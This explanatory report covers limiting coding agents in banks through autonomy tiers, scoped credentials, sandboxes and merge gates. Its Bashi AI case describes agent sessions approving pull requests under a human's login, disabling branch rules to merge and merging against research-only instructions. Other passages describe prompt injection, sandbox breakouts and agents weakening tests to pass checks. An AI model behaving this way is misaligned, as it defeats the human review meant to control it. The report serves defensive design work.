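The same product can need several profiles, because an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment is a different deployment from one with production credentials.

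There are five autonomy tiers. The coding examples in this table are illustrations, since the paper takes its own from other banking work.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over if it cannot continue | Coding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | A person is already doing the task | Explains why a test fails |
| T1 | Performs single actions when a person asks for each one | The person | Rewrites one function on request |
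| T2 | Carries out a task of many steps, with a person's approval for every material action | The person, who stays involved throughout | Upgrades a library and waits for approval to merge |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handover | Merges routine fixes and refers unusual ones |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside fixed bounds, while software blocks everything else | The system, which moves to a tested safe state | Releases a narrow type of patch by itself |

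A deployment with undefined limits or no defined fallback receives the status U, for unprofiled, and the bank must fix it, suspend it or formally accept it as a high risk. The tier also depends on what people do in practice. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, a deployment configured as T2 counts as T3.

The paper sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. These matter most for code:

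| Class | Coding example | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Read or retrieve | Search a repository | Not applicable |
| A2: Analyse or compute | Run tests | Not applicable |
| A3: Draft for a person | Write code | Fully reversible |
| A5: Write internally | Open a pull request | Reversible |
| A6: Submit or commit internally | Merge | Semi-reversible |
| A11: Change access or infrastructure | Deploy to production or change branch protection | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
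| A12: Delegate or spawn | Create another agent or give it credentials | Increases what the agent can do |

The remaining classes cover recommendations, messages to outsiders, transactions, payments and regulatory filings. The paper does not assign running tests or saving a branch to a class, but A2 and A5 are the closest fits. It does not list approving a pull request either, so a bank should explicitly prohibit it.

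An action's class can understate its effect. If every merge automatically triggers a release, merging is classed as A6 but has the consequences of A11, so the bank should grade it as A11.

Reading is the lowest level on the scale, and Hsu and colleagues explicitly exclude data leaks and theft from the profile. In a separate note, they say that the sensitivity of the data an agent can reach can considerably raise the risk of a read-only agent. Data sensitivity is too important to a bank to be left to a secondary note. A profile that permits A1 gives no useful information about reading until the repositories are listed under O, so the bank also needs its own reading grade.

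The paper includes a sample profile for a coding agent at T2. It covers internal services of secondary importance and has these limits:

| Permitted | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Read code | Merge |
| Run tests | Deploy |
| Draft code | Change branch protection or access controls |
| Open and comment on pull requests | Change the pipeline's configuration |
| | Access secrets |

The controls are human approval to merge, a repository token with only the permissions the agent needs, and a full log of the agent's actions. The profile excludes customer-facing systems and any change that affects access control or production deployment, which need separate assessments. It expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

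The sample lets the agent open a pull request without approval. If the pipeline run can reach secrets and the bank has removed the approval step before it, opening the pull request is itself a material action, and a person should approve it at T2.

One strength of the scheme is that someone can prove a profile wrong. The claim about actions is false if the agent's actual permissions go beyond A+. For example, the claim in this sample profile would be false if the bank gave the agent GitHub's Write role with no other restrictions, because that role also allows merging.

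Several agents together can also do what none could do alone. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that builds a transaction and a third that submits it. Similarly, if an agent that can read a trading algorithm can pass text to one that opens pull requests elsewhere, the algorithm can be copied out of its repository. The profile should therefore describe what the agents can do as a group.

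### Limits for three invented repositories

Suppose a bank wants to use a coding agent on three repositories. The first holds an internal reporting tool that shows managers how much each project has spent. The second holds the payments service, which sends money for customers, and the third holds the trading algorithm, which decides when the bank buys and sells shares. The bank has searched all three for secrets, cancelled the ones it found, and given the agent copies of the first two with no client data in their tests or history.

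| | Reporting tool | Payments service | Trading algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the code is wrong | Low | High | High |
| Harm if the wrong person reads it | Low | Medium | High |
| Tier | T2 | T2 | No agent admitted |
| Permitted | Read the tool and the chart library it uses; run tests; write code on a branch; open and comment on pull requests | For an approved library upgrade only: read the service and the library; run tests on invented payments; write code on a branch; open a pull request | None |
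| Prohibited | Approve, merge or deploy; change permissions or the pipeline; access secrets; start other agents | Everything prohibited for the reporting tool; change payment limits, the choice of recipient or identity checks; read customer payments or production logs | Everything, including reading and searching |

The reporting tool fits the sample profile closely. In the scheme's notation, its permitted set A+ is {A1, A2, A3, part of A5}, and A− contains A6 to A12. The setting O lists two repositories, but the agent may write to only one. A developer could use the agent for any routine change to the tool, since a mistake would at worst show a manager a wrong figure until someone corrected it.

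The payments service falls outside the sample profile because it serves customers, so the bank has to assess it separately. The permitted actions resemble those in the profile but apply to one task instead of all routine work. Limiting the agent to library upgrades also makes its pull requests easier to judge, because any change to a payment limit is clearly outside the task. Requiring a code owner's approval for files that contain payment limits gives the bank a second chance to catch such a change.

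These two deployments need separate credentials. If one credential gave access to both repositories, an agent working on the reporting tool could also read and change the payments service, and the narrower limits would not be enforced.

Read-only access would not protect the trading algorithm, because the harm comes from reading it. The bank leaves the algorithm's repository out of O in the profile of every agent not dedicated to it, and out of every index those agents can search. The team that owns the algorithm could still ask for a dedicated agent at T0, which would read only this repository and suggest changes on screen. Before agreeing, the bank would have to decide where the model may run and who may see the session records, because both would contain the strategy.

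## Giving an agent its own identity and credentials

A code server applies permissions to accounts and to the tokens that programs use in place of a password. It can enforce the payments service limits on an agent only if the agent signs in with an account or token that carries those limits. A bank can let the agent use the developer's login or create an agent identity, an account that only the agent uses. This choice affects what the agent can do and whose name appears on its work.

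### Borrowing the developer's login

An agent running on a developer's computer can gain access to that person's login without anyone deciding it should, because the computer stores the developer's Git credentials and programs the developer starts can use them. This happened in a large mathematics project, according to "Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE" (2026). Early agent sessions committed changes under the names of the people whose computers they ran on, without noting that an agent was involved. The team set up dedicated agent accounts only later. Of the project's 2,778 commits, 788 carry an explicit sign of an agent, and the account names don't show how many of the others came from one.

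Researchers who study public code also have difficulty identifying agents' work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) searched the text of pull requests for phrases that particular agents leave behind, because some agents post under the user's login.

Borrowing a developer's credentials has advantages. The bank has no new account to manage, the agent can work wherever the developer already works, and every change carries the name of a person who can answer for it. Randall argues in a personal blog that traceability requires one named identity on the change and a different one on the approval. Agents that commit under a shared service account, with nobody answerable, don't meet that requirement.

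The disadvantage is that the agent also gets all the developer's other permissions. A senior engineer on the payments service may be able to approve colleagues' changes, merge them and alter the branch rules, none of which a library upgrade requires. If prompt injection misleads the agent, the server treats its actions as the engineer's. To cut the agent off, the bank may have to cancel credentials that the engineer also needs.

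A narrower form of borrowing uses an app that acts on the developer's behalf. On GitHub, an app is a registered program with its own permissions. When it acts for a developer, its token is limited to the permissions and repositories that the developer and the app both have. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes a coding agent that works this way and opens pull requests with the developer as the author. GitHub's audit log lists the developer as the actor but marks the access as an app's, so an auditor who checks for that mark can separate the agent's actions from the developer's.

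### Limiting an agent's own account

To give an agent its own identity on GitHub, the bank registers an app and installs it on named repositories. When a task starts, the bank's software requests a token for the app that expires after one hour. According to GitHub, the software can limit the token to up to 500 of the repositories where the app is installed and to fewer permissions than the app holds, but it can't add permissions. If the request doesn't specify repositories or permissions, the token covers every repository and every permission in the installation. The bank therefore has to program its software to set these limits in each request.

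For the library upgrade, that software would request two tokens, because each token applies the same permissions to all its repositories. One would allow reading the library's repository, and the other would allow reading and writing in the payments service's repository. If the upgrade took longer than an hour, the software could check that the bank's approval was still valid before requesting replacements. The key that proves the software represents the app lasts much longer than the tokens, so the bank should keep it away from the agent. An agent that could read the key could use it to obtain a token for the whole installation.

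Tokens for acting on a developer's behalf last eight hours by default, and the app can renew them with a refresh token that lasts six months. GitHub lets customers turn expiry off. An earlier version of Cognition's *GitHub Enterprise Server Integration*, which covers customers that run GitHub on their own servers, told them to turn it off so users wouldn't have to authorise Devin again. Cognition now supports either setting. A bank that followed the old instruction should check for any remaining tokens with no expiry date.

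Devin can also connect through a service account, an ordinary user account that the bank creates for it. Cognition lists the permissions this account needs: read and write access to code, issues and pull requests, and read access to basic facts about the repository. The list does not include permission to change the branch rules. Write access to code can let Devin merge changes as well as save a branch, and Cognition recommends branch protection so that checks must pass before Devin can merge.

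Cognition also recommends giving Devin's app access to all repositories on a customer's server, then using Devin's own settings to control which groups of users can reach each one. A bank that did this would depend on those settings, rather than on GitHub, to keep Devin from opening the trading algorithm. Mistral instead advises granting its agent the narrowest access that fits the work. That is the better rule for a bank, even though someone has to update the list of permitted repositories whenever a task needs another one.

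The bank should also consider where the agent's credentials are stored. Anthropic says that in Claude Code cloud sessions running on its infrastructure, the GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine where the agent works. The agent's requests go through a proxy, an intermediate server that adds the credentials. An attacker who misleads the agent therefore cannot make it reveal the credentials, but could still make it use the proxy to do anything those credentials permit.

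Anthropic does not offer these sessions to customers who use its models through Amazon Bedrock, as MUFG's bank in Japan does, or to those who manage their own encryption keys. A bank in either position would have to build a similar proxy itself.

| | Developer's own login | App acting for the developer | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Everything the developer can do | Only what both the developer and the app can do | Whatever the bank grants, which may exceed the developer's own access |
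| Name on the pull request | Developer | Developer, with the app marked | Agent |
| How long access lasts on GitHub | As long as the developer's credentials work | Eight hours by default, renewable | One hour for an app's token; until a date the bank sets for a service account's |

An agent with its own account can have more access than the developer using it, because the server checks only the agent's permissions. A shared Devin organization can create the same problem. The bank's software should therefore check, before starting a task, that the person asking is allowed to open the repositories involved.

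### Linking a change to the person who requested it

A separate account resolves Randall's objection only if the bank can trace each change to a person. GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who gave it the task as co-author. GitHub also added a permanent link from each commit to the log of the session that produced it, so a reviewer can look up the original request and the steps that followed (*Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026).

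GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has also signed its commits since April 2026 (*Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). A signature is a cryptographic mark that shows which account made a commit and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the code is correct or that a person agreed to it. Before the agent could sign commits, it could not work in any repository that required signatures.

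Devin leaves more of this to the customer. An administrator can have it open pull requests under its own name, under the requester's name if they have linked their account, or only under the requester's name. The choice can affect who is able to approve the work. GitHub says that it doesn't count the requester's approval on Copilot's pull requests, but it doesn't state this rule for other agents. A bank should therefore test whether developers can approve work they requested from Devin when the pull request carries Devin's name.

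Git records both an author, who wrote a change, and a committer, who saved it. GitHub checks a commit's signature against the committer's email address, so a commit signed with Devin's shared key will not verify if a user is listed as the committer. By default, each Devin user chooses how to fill the two fields. Cognition offers a setting that names the user as author and Devin as committer, so the signature can verify and the requester's name stays on the change.

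GitHub advises companies that want a record across many repositories to copy its audit log to their own monitoring system. The log shows whether an agent performed an action and identifies the session and the user. Session transcripts, which show the commands the agent ran, are harder to keep because GitHub does not let customers export them. A bank that must hold its own records therefore cannot rely only on the link in the commit.

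These records show who started a task but not whether anyone checked the result. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examined 121 documents covering four coding agents, the controls on code servers and the vendors' terms. It found no documented record that a user had done the checking the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that an account submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change, so a bank also needs to keep the reviews themselves.

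### The audit at Bashi AI

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software reads borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. In autumn 2026 it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's controls over its customers' data, and planned to use GitHub's approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change. When its technical lead tested that evidence, he found that 71 of 263 merges had only approvals that an agent had submitted through his own account (Manji, 2026, *Who Approved This?*).

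The engineering team had three people. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. The agents had no accounts of their own and all used his GitHub login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch rules. One session reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another carried out merges.

The study covers all 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October. Manji associated 657 of them with agents, 229 because they carried an explicit mark and the other 428 because they came from his account. Surviving transcripts allowed 342 of the unmarked ones to be checked, and an agent session had opened 330 of those.

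From 3 October the server consistently required an approval from someone other than the author and a passing test before any merge into the main version. Manji also checked GitHub's records for each merge to confirm that the approval and the passing test came before it and applied to the exact version merged. All 263 merges, excluding automatic library updates, met these conditions.

To find out who had submitted the approvals, he searched about 2,240 saved session files for commands that approve or merge a pull request. He matched each command to the event that followed it on GitHub, within ten minutes for a direct command and within four hours for a script that waits for tests. In a hand check of random samples, all 15 approval matches and 14 of 15 merge matches were right.

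From 28 September onwards, agent sessions submitted every approval that Manji's account gave to a colleague's pull request. Seventy-one merges, 27% of the total, had no other valid approval. In 57 of these, the change also carried an agent's mark, so agents had both helped write the code and submitted the approval, while GitHub showed one person as the author and another as the approver. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

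Manji decided some of the 71 merges himself and had a session pass on his decisions. He left others to sessions, but he kept no record of which were which. The remaining 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but it is also unclear how much human judgement went into them, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer said that review agents read the code and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and made the decision.

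Borrowed credentials also gave the agents control over the branch rules meant to restrain them. On 25 September a session switched off enforcement of the rules for administrators, and the session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before switching it back on. Four days later a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Agent sessions made every change to the branch rules that Manji found in the transcripts, though some were made under a recorded emergency procedure.

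Written instructions were a weak substitute for permissions. In August an agent that had been told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The company later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but no technical control enforced 35 of them. An account without administrator rights could not have changed the branch rules, and a read-only account could not have merged anything.

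Separate accounts would not have fixed everything. On 1 October, while enforcement was off, a merge script read the wrong status and recorded a test as passed for four merges when it had failed or had not yet run. On 14 October, an agent merged seven linked pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds, six of them before their new versions had been tested. The company's rules allowed this, and the combined change received a fresh approval and test before it reached the main version. Giving the agent its own identity would only have corrected the history of those merges, which attributes all seven to Manji.

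Manji proposes giving each agent role its own identity and letting only people change the branch rules. This is not enough on GitHub, because an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. He therefore suggests requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as code owners. The record of a person's decision should also come through a channel the agent cannot use, since the agent's own note about who decided is only a claim.

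Manji's other proposals include logging every change to the branch rules and the reason for it, requiring approval from someone other than the last person who pushed code, and repeating his check of approvals and tests on a schedule. Most of his proposals are untested, and the company adopted only one during the study, a merge script that reads the correct test result. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using his account, although he planned to separate them from it before the audit and to disclose the approvals they had submitted.

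The study covers one company and one repository, and the period of steady enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and manages the two engineers he surveyed. The company will not release the transcripts, and no outside auditor has assessed the evidence. His GitHub plan did not include access to the organisation's audit log, so the history of the branch rules comes from transcripts and from a change log that agents had helped to write. The change log had recorded the four false test results as genuine.

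The 27% is therefore a poor guide to how often this happens in banks, which have larger teams and can separate administrators from developers. But any server that records only the account will record an agent's approval as a person's if the agent uses that person's login. Manji's findings reflect badly on him and his company, so he is less likely to have exaggerated them.

### BNY's employees and Citi's systems

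BNY and Citi describe agents in nearly opposite terms. BNY treats its digital employees much like staff, and Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails* reports that the bank was also considering giving them access to Microsoft Teams. Citi's David Griffiths wants agents to have entitlements and identity as other systems do, and told American Banker that he was "very wary of over-anthropomorphizing AI agents".

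The two views could lead to the same permissions. A login is an identity, and BNY's rule that each instance works within a narrow team is an entitlement in Griffiths's sense. Griffiths did not say whether Devin acts at Citi under its own name or the developer's, and Devin can do either.

The difference is more likely to be in what an account receives by default. A new employee typically gets a mailbox, membership of the team's groups and access that lasts until they change jobs. An administrator setting up an account for a system can start with no permissions, add each one for a stated purpose, and issue tokens that expire after the task. BNY could do the same for a digital employee, but it would have to depart from the usual way of setting up staff accounts.

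The employee model also carries a risk in code review. If two digital employees have ordinary user accounts with GitHub's Write role, one can approve the other's patch, and the server will count that as a second person's approval unless a rule requires the approval to come from a person. BNY says a human manager approves its agents' patches, but it has not said whether its server would reject an approval from another agent.

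## Restricting the environment in which an agent runs

An agent's account limits what it can do on the code server, but the agent runs its commands on another machine. If that machine holds a database password or has a connection to the trading network, the agent may be able to use either without permission from the code server. A bank can prevent this with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. The sandbox must enforce these limits even when someone has deliberately misled the agent.

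### Prompt injection through issues, documentation and packages

Prompt injection works because a model receives the developer's request, the files it opens and the output of its commands as one long text, and cannot reliably tell the developer's instructions from the material it is supposed to work on.

An attacker could plant instructions in several places that the agent may read while upgrading the date library. The agent may look through the library's issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a public project. It may read the documentation to find out what replaced the two renamed functions. The package also contains notes and comments, and it can print error messages that the agent reads when a test fails. An attacker could add a line to any of these claiming that the upgrade requires sending a configuration file to an outside address.

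A malicious package can also do harm without misleading the model, because installing or testing the package runs its code. Better training against prompt injection would not prevent this, but a sandbox limits the damage whether or not the model is misled.

In August 2026, *A Simple Website Summary Just Exposed the Limits of AI Coding Guardrails* (Smith, 2026) reported that a researcher had hijacked Claude Code with a request to summarise a website. The attack could run code on the user's machine. Claude Code was in auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. AI vendors consider the gaps the attack exposed out of scope, so a bank should not count on a fix. Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

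### Where the agent can run

An agent running without a sandbox on a developer's laptop can reach whatever the developer can, including saved passwords and internal systems. Anthropic says that even a sandboxed agent sends the developer's requests and the files it reads to the company that runs the model.

Some tools send much more than the model needs for a task. *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo* (Smith, 2026) reports that the AI company Z.ai withdrew features of its coding tool ZCode after the tool had uploaded whole repositories to the cloud. Code can leave a bank this way without an attacker, so the bank needs to know what a tool uploads for indexing or storage as well as what it sends to the model.

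The bank can instead run the agent on a machine it manages. In 2025 JPMorgan had not settled how much access to give agents, but it has reportedly taken this approach. Blake (2026), in *Claude Code Capped at $2,000 Monthly by JPMorgan*, writes that developers in earlier pilots ran Claude directly from their desktops, while the bank's newer system, Devspace, runs agents in containers on Amazon's cloud, grants access for each task and logs what happens. Blake does not name a source for these details, so they deserve less weight than a statement from the bank. A container isolates a program and its files but shares the core of the operating system with other programs on the machine.

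In a design published on AWS re:Post, Amazon's technical forum, Claude Code runs on managed machines with no internet access and reaches the model through a private connection. Developers see the session as a video stream and cannot copy text or files in or out. This makes it hard to take code out, but it also prevents developers from pasting in an error message from a window outside the session.

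In the vendor's cloud, the agent works on a copy of the repository outside the bank. It cannot reach the bank's internal systems unless the bank opens a connection. GitHub recommends running its agent on GitHub's own hosted machines because each job gets a new virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which GitHub destroys afterwards. Nothing the agent leaves on the machine can therefore affect the next task. Cognition's *Enterprise Deployment* also describes a separate environment for a single customer, with a private connection to that customer's network, but Cognition still runs it.

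A vendor's product installed inside the bank's own network can still process some of the bank's data outside it. Cognition's *VPC Deployment Overview* describes a version of Devin whose working machines run in the customer's private section of a cloud service. Cognition says it stores no customer data outside the customer's environment, but the part of Devin that decides each action runs in Cognition's cloud and processes pieces of the customer's text there. Cognition's *Devin Outposts* describes a newer arrangement in which the customer's machines run every command and edit every file, while Cognition's cloud still does the planning.

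An agent inside the network can also reach more systems. Cognition's *Introducing Devin Outposts* (2026) promotes Outposts for work with internal services and staging databases, which hold data for testing a release. A misled agent could use the same connections. Cognition recommends its single-customer hosting for security-conscious organisations because Outposts customers must secure the machines themselves. Cognition sells that hosting, but its warning about the extra work is reasonable.

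| Where the agent runs | What it can reach | What leaves the bank | Who secures the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Whatever the developer can, unless a sandbox prevents it | Requests and the files the agent reads | The bank and the developer |
| Machine managed by the bank | What the bank connects to it | Requests and the files the agent reads | The bank |
| Vendor's cloud | The repository copy and any systems the bank opens to it | The repository copy, plus the requests | The vendor |
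| Vendor's product in the bank's network | Nearby internal systems, unless the bank blocks them | Requests and pieces of the files, sent to the vendor's cloud | Mainly the bank |

The repository's reading grade should guide the choice of where the agent runs. The vendor's cloud may be acceptable for work on the reporting tool, whose code reveals little. For work on the payments service, the agent should run on a managed machine that the bank deletes after each task. Even that machine would not keep the trading algorithm inside the bank if the model runs outside it.

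### File isolation

File isolation limits which files the agent's commands can read or change. It can stop a misled agent from reading passwords stored elsewhere on the machine, or from editing a startup file so that an attacker's code runs the next time the developer opens a terminal.

OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, which lets them change files only in the project folder and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When on, it similarly restricts changes, but commands can still read most files on the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless someone blocks access to those files.

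Claude Code's sandbox covers only the commands that the agent runs in a shell, the text interface to the operating system. Anthropic says that the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, so a sandbox rule that hides a password file from commands does not stop the built-in reader from opening it. To put everything behind one boundary, the bank has to run the whole program inside a container or virtual machine. A virtual machine separates the agent most strongly because it does not share the core of its operating system with the host machine.

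Some ordinary work fails inside the sandbox. Docker, a common tool for running containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and some Git merges fail because they need to replace protected files. Claude Code can then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. A developer who sees this offer often may start accepting it automatically, so the bank should disable the option and approve a short list of commands that can run outside the sandbox, where they have the developer's full access.

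### Outbound connections to approved addresses

Limiting an agent's outbound connections to approved addresses removes most of the ways a misled agent could send out confidential code it has read. Anthropic says this limit and file isolation depend on each other, because an agent with open network access could send out any key it can read, and an agent that can change system files could use them to gain network access.

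Codex's commands have no network access by default. Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of approved addresses and prompts the user about each new one. GitHub's cloud agent has a firewall on by default, but it allows access to public sources of software packages. Cognition strongly recommends internet access for Devin's workspace, since Devin has to reach repositories and other development tools. A bank could limit that access to the addresses of those repositories and tools.

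Each entry on the list of approved addresses should be as narrow as possible. Cursor's coding agent needs access to one Amazon storage address to upload screenshots and videos. Cursor warns against approving all the storage addresses in the same Amazon region, because a misled agent could then send data to any of them, including one that an attacker rents. Approving all of github.com creates a similar risk.

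The vendor's firewall may also miss some connections. GitHub says its firewall covers only programs the agent starts through its command tool, and sophisticated attacks may get past it. Claude Code's network filter checks the name of the destination but by default does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program can sometimes disguise where it is connecting. Sandboxes can fail altogether. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents broke out of their sandboxes three times and attacked other companies' systems. The bank should therefore enforce the same list on its own network, outside the machine where the agent runs.

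Restricting network access prevents the agent from freely looking up an unfamiliar error or reading a library's website. Codex's default web search partly makes up for this by using OpenAI's stored index of pages, which exposes the agent to hostile text less often than live pages would. Most database programs also cannot connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to an approved address, because they ignore its network filter. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it, which helps a reviewer decide whether the agent had a good reason for the attempt.

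### An internal mirror for software packages

If the agent cannot download packages from the internet, the bank needs an internal mirror, which is its own store of approved packages. The mirror keeps the agent from installing a malicious release that nobody at the bank has checked, or a package named to resemble the right one.

Even after the mirror is added to GitHub's approved addresses, an agent can still reach the public sources because the default list allows them. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes settings that let administrators add the mirror for every repository, turn off the default list and stop individual repositories from adding addresses. Until an administrator changes these settings, the firewall is configured separately for each repository.

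With a mirror, an agent cannot start the date library upgrade until someone has approved the new version. If the new version fixes a security flaw, the delay leaves the flaw in place for longer, so the bank needs a quick route for urgent fixes.

The cloud version of Codex downloads packages in a setup stage with network access, and the agent then works offline unless the customer enables internet access. This suits an upgrade whose packages are known in advance, but the offline agent cannot fetch a package it later finds it needs. Setup should still use the mirror, because a malicious package could run its code while the network is open. GitHub's agent also has setup steps, which run outside the agent's firewall, so a person should review any change to the file that defines them.

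### Secrets and test data

If the sandbox contains no secrets, a misled agent cannot reveal any. During setup, Codex's cloud version provides the secrets a customer has configured, then removes them before the agent starts. Devin's private-cloud version loads secrets as environment variables, settings that programs on the machine can read. It hides the values on the user's screen, but the agent's commands can still read them.

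Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so someone has to name each file or variable. It can also give commands a placeholder instead of a credential and insert the real value only in requests to approved addresses, much like the proxy in Anthropic's cloud sessions. The credential still needs narrow permissions.

Removing secrets breaks tests that log in to another system. The bank can provide a separate login for a test system that holds no client data and has no connection to production.

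That test system can use artificial or masked data. Artificial data consists of invented customers and payments, so a leak exposes nobody. Masked data comes from real records, with names, account numbers and other identifying details replaced. It keeps more of the variety in real payments, but someone who knows about a transaction may still be able to identify the client from an unusual amount and date.

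Both invented and masked data make some faults harder to find. Invented payments may lack the odd formatting that made a real one fail. Masking can also introduce errors. A random replacement for an international account number will usually fail the number's built-in check, and a customer's records will no longer match if the customer is given different replacements in two tables. When a fault depends on a real message, a developer who is allowed to see it can write an invented one that fails in the same way and give that to the agent.

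### Connected tools

An agent can use connected tools to search the bank's ticketing system, query a database or read internal documentation. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link an agent to other programs. A list of approved tools keeps developers from adding one that nobody has reviewed.

Connected tools can bypass the other controls. In Claude Code, MCP programs on the developer's machine run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. GitHub's firewall does not cover MCP programs either. An agent with no network access of its own could send data out through a connected messaging tool. A ticketing tool can also expose the agent to prompt injection if customers or suppliers can write tickets.

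The strength of an approved list depends on how the software recognises a tool. GitHub says its registry check compares names, can be bypassed, and does not apply to the cloud agent. GitHub recommends requiring review of changes to tool configuration files, although that does not control the cloud agent either. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex enables an MCP tool only if both its name and identity match an approved entry. A different program with an approved name would therefore fail the check.

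Reviewing every tool takes time, and without the ticketing tool, an agent needs a developer to copy in fault details. The bank can reduce the work by approving a read-only version first. A read-only tool is still risky if it can reach client data, so the review should cover what the tool can return as well as what it can change.

### A log of every command

A log lets the bank find out what a misled agent read, ran and tried to send, but it can't prevent those actions by itself. Codex's log export is off by default. Once the bank turns it on, the export records the agent's tool use, the results, and each decision to approve or deny an action. OpenAI advises customers not to record the text of users' requests unless their policy permits it, because requests can contain code and sensitive data.

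OpenAI (2026) does record those requests in its own use of Codex. An ordinary security alert shows that a program started or a file changed, and the request helps explain why. After an alert, an AI system examines the logs and sends its analysis to the security team. A bank that does the same needs to restrict who can read the logs, since they may contain confidential code.

A command log can also omit what a program does after it starts. For example, the entry for a test run may not show that a package contacted an outside address, so the bank needs network logs too. The bank should store both logs on a system that the agent cannot change. GitHub lets administrators view full session transcripts for 28 days, which may be too short for an investigation that starts months after a release.

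### Default settings and locks

The defaults differ enough that a bank cannot apply one vendor's assumptions to another.

| Product | Restrictions on by default | What the bank still has to set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | None from the sandbox, which is off | Turn the sandbox on; stop Claude Code from starting without it; forbid retries outside it; lock the approved addresses and readable files |
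| Codex on a developer's machine | Changes limited to the workspace; no network access for commands | Forbid the mode that removes the sandbox; approve connected tools; turn on log export |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Isolated container; no network after setup; secrets removed before the agent starts | Keep the network off or approve specific addresses |
| GitHub's cloud agent | Firewall on, with public package sources allowed | Enforce the firewall for every repository; replace the public sources with the mirror; forbid local additions |
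| Devin in Cognition's shared cloud | A separate machine for each session | Decide which internal systems and outside addresses it can reach |

In Codex, an administrator can lock restrictions by setting requirements that users cannot override. The administrator can also list the permission profiles that users may choose. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex then denies every profile not on the list, including any that a later version adds.

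The locks on Claude Code's settings have more gaps. According to a University of Vermont guide, users can widen the sandbox's rules on reading files because Claude Code combines their settings with the administrator's. Anthropic provides a lock to prevent this and another for network addresses, but no equivalent for the setting that lets commands run outside the sandbox, so developers can still add commands to it. The sandbox does not work directly on Windows. A bank that needs a firm boundary should run all of Claude Code on a managed machine and use its device controls to block installation elsewhere.

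GitHub offers similar controls to companies that use Copilot in JetBrains code editors. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Guardrails on Copilot's Sandbox Inside JetBrains IDEs*, reports that administrators can set Copilot's file and network limits centrally and verify that the software enforces them.

### Checking that software enforces a restriction

Even if an agent has followed a written instruction such as "do not contact outside addresses" for months, a malicious package might still cause it to break that instruction. Hsu and colleagues say that a shared platform for building agents should make forbidden actions unavailable in software, not merely prohibit them by policy. They also count a claim about safeguards as false if a documented control is missing from the running configuration.

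The most direct way to test a sandbox is to attempt something harmless that it should block. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create an empty file outside the folders it may change. The tester should look for an error from the operating system, such as "Operation not permitted". If the model declines to try, the sandbox has not been tested. Typing the command into Claude Code does not test it either, because commands entered that way usually run outside the sandbox.

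Codex has a command that runs a chosen program inside its sandbox without involving the model, which removes this ambiguity. For a network test, the tester should first confirm that the address works from an unrestricted machine, since a connection to a broken address would fail even without the sandbox. The bank's own network log should then show the blocked attempt.

The tester should also try to remove the restriction with an ordinary developer's account, and open a repository whose settings file specifies looser rules. Another useful test is to start the agent on a machine where the sandbox cannot run. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox, so a setting that looks correct to the administrator may have no effect on that machine.

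The bank needs to repeat these checks after every update. Platform Engineering describes an unnamed large trading firm that had disabled certain policies in Cursor, but a software update turned them back on. The firm then ran agents in breach of its own rules for two weeks. A bank can guard against the same problem by running the blocked-file and blocked-address tests automatically before it releases a new version to developers.

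## Deciding who may open, approve and merge a change

A sandbox confines an agent while it works, but the agent's code leaves the sandbox when the agent opens a pull request. The bank then depends on the merge gate, the set of conditions that the code server checks before it accepts a change into the main version. The approvals in that gate used to come from people, but in autumn 2026 GitHub and Anthropic released review agents whose approvals can also count. A bank now has to decide which changes still need a person's approval.

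### The merge gate step by step

Suppose the agent has finished the date library upgrade and the change needs to go into the payments service's protected main branch. The protection works only if every change to that branch must go through a pull request. GitHub advises companies to require a pull request with at least one approval on every important branch, and to block force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history and could remove a merged change without review.

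The server then waits for the checks the bank requires, which include tests and can include a scan for known security weaknesses. The bank can tie each check to the app that runs it, so that the agent cannot set the result itself. But the agent can still make a check pass by weakening a test, for example by deleting the line that compares time zones. A reviewer should therefore read changes to the tests as carefully as changes to the service.

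If the bank keeps a list of code owners, the server automatically requests a review from the owner of any file being changed. But until an administrator also turns on the rule that requires the owner's approval, changes can merge without it, even though review requests go out as expected.

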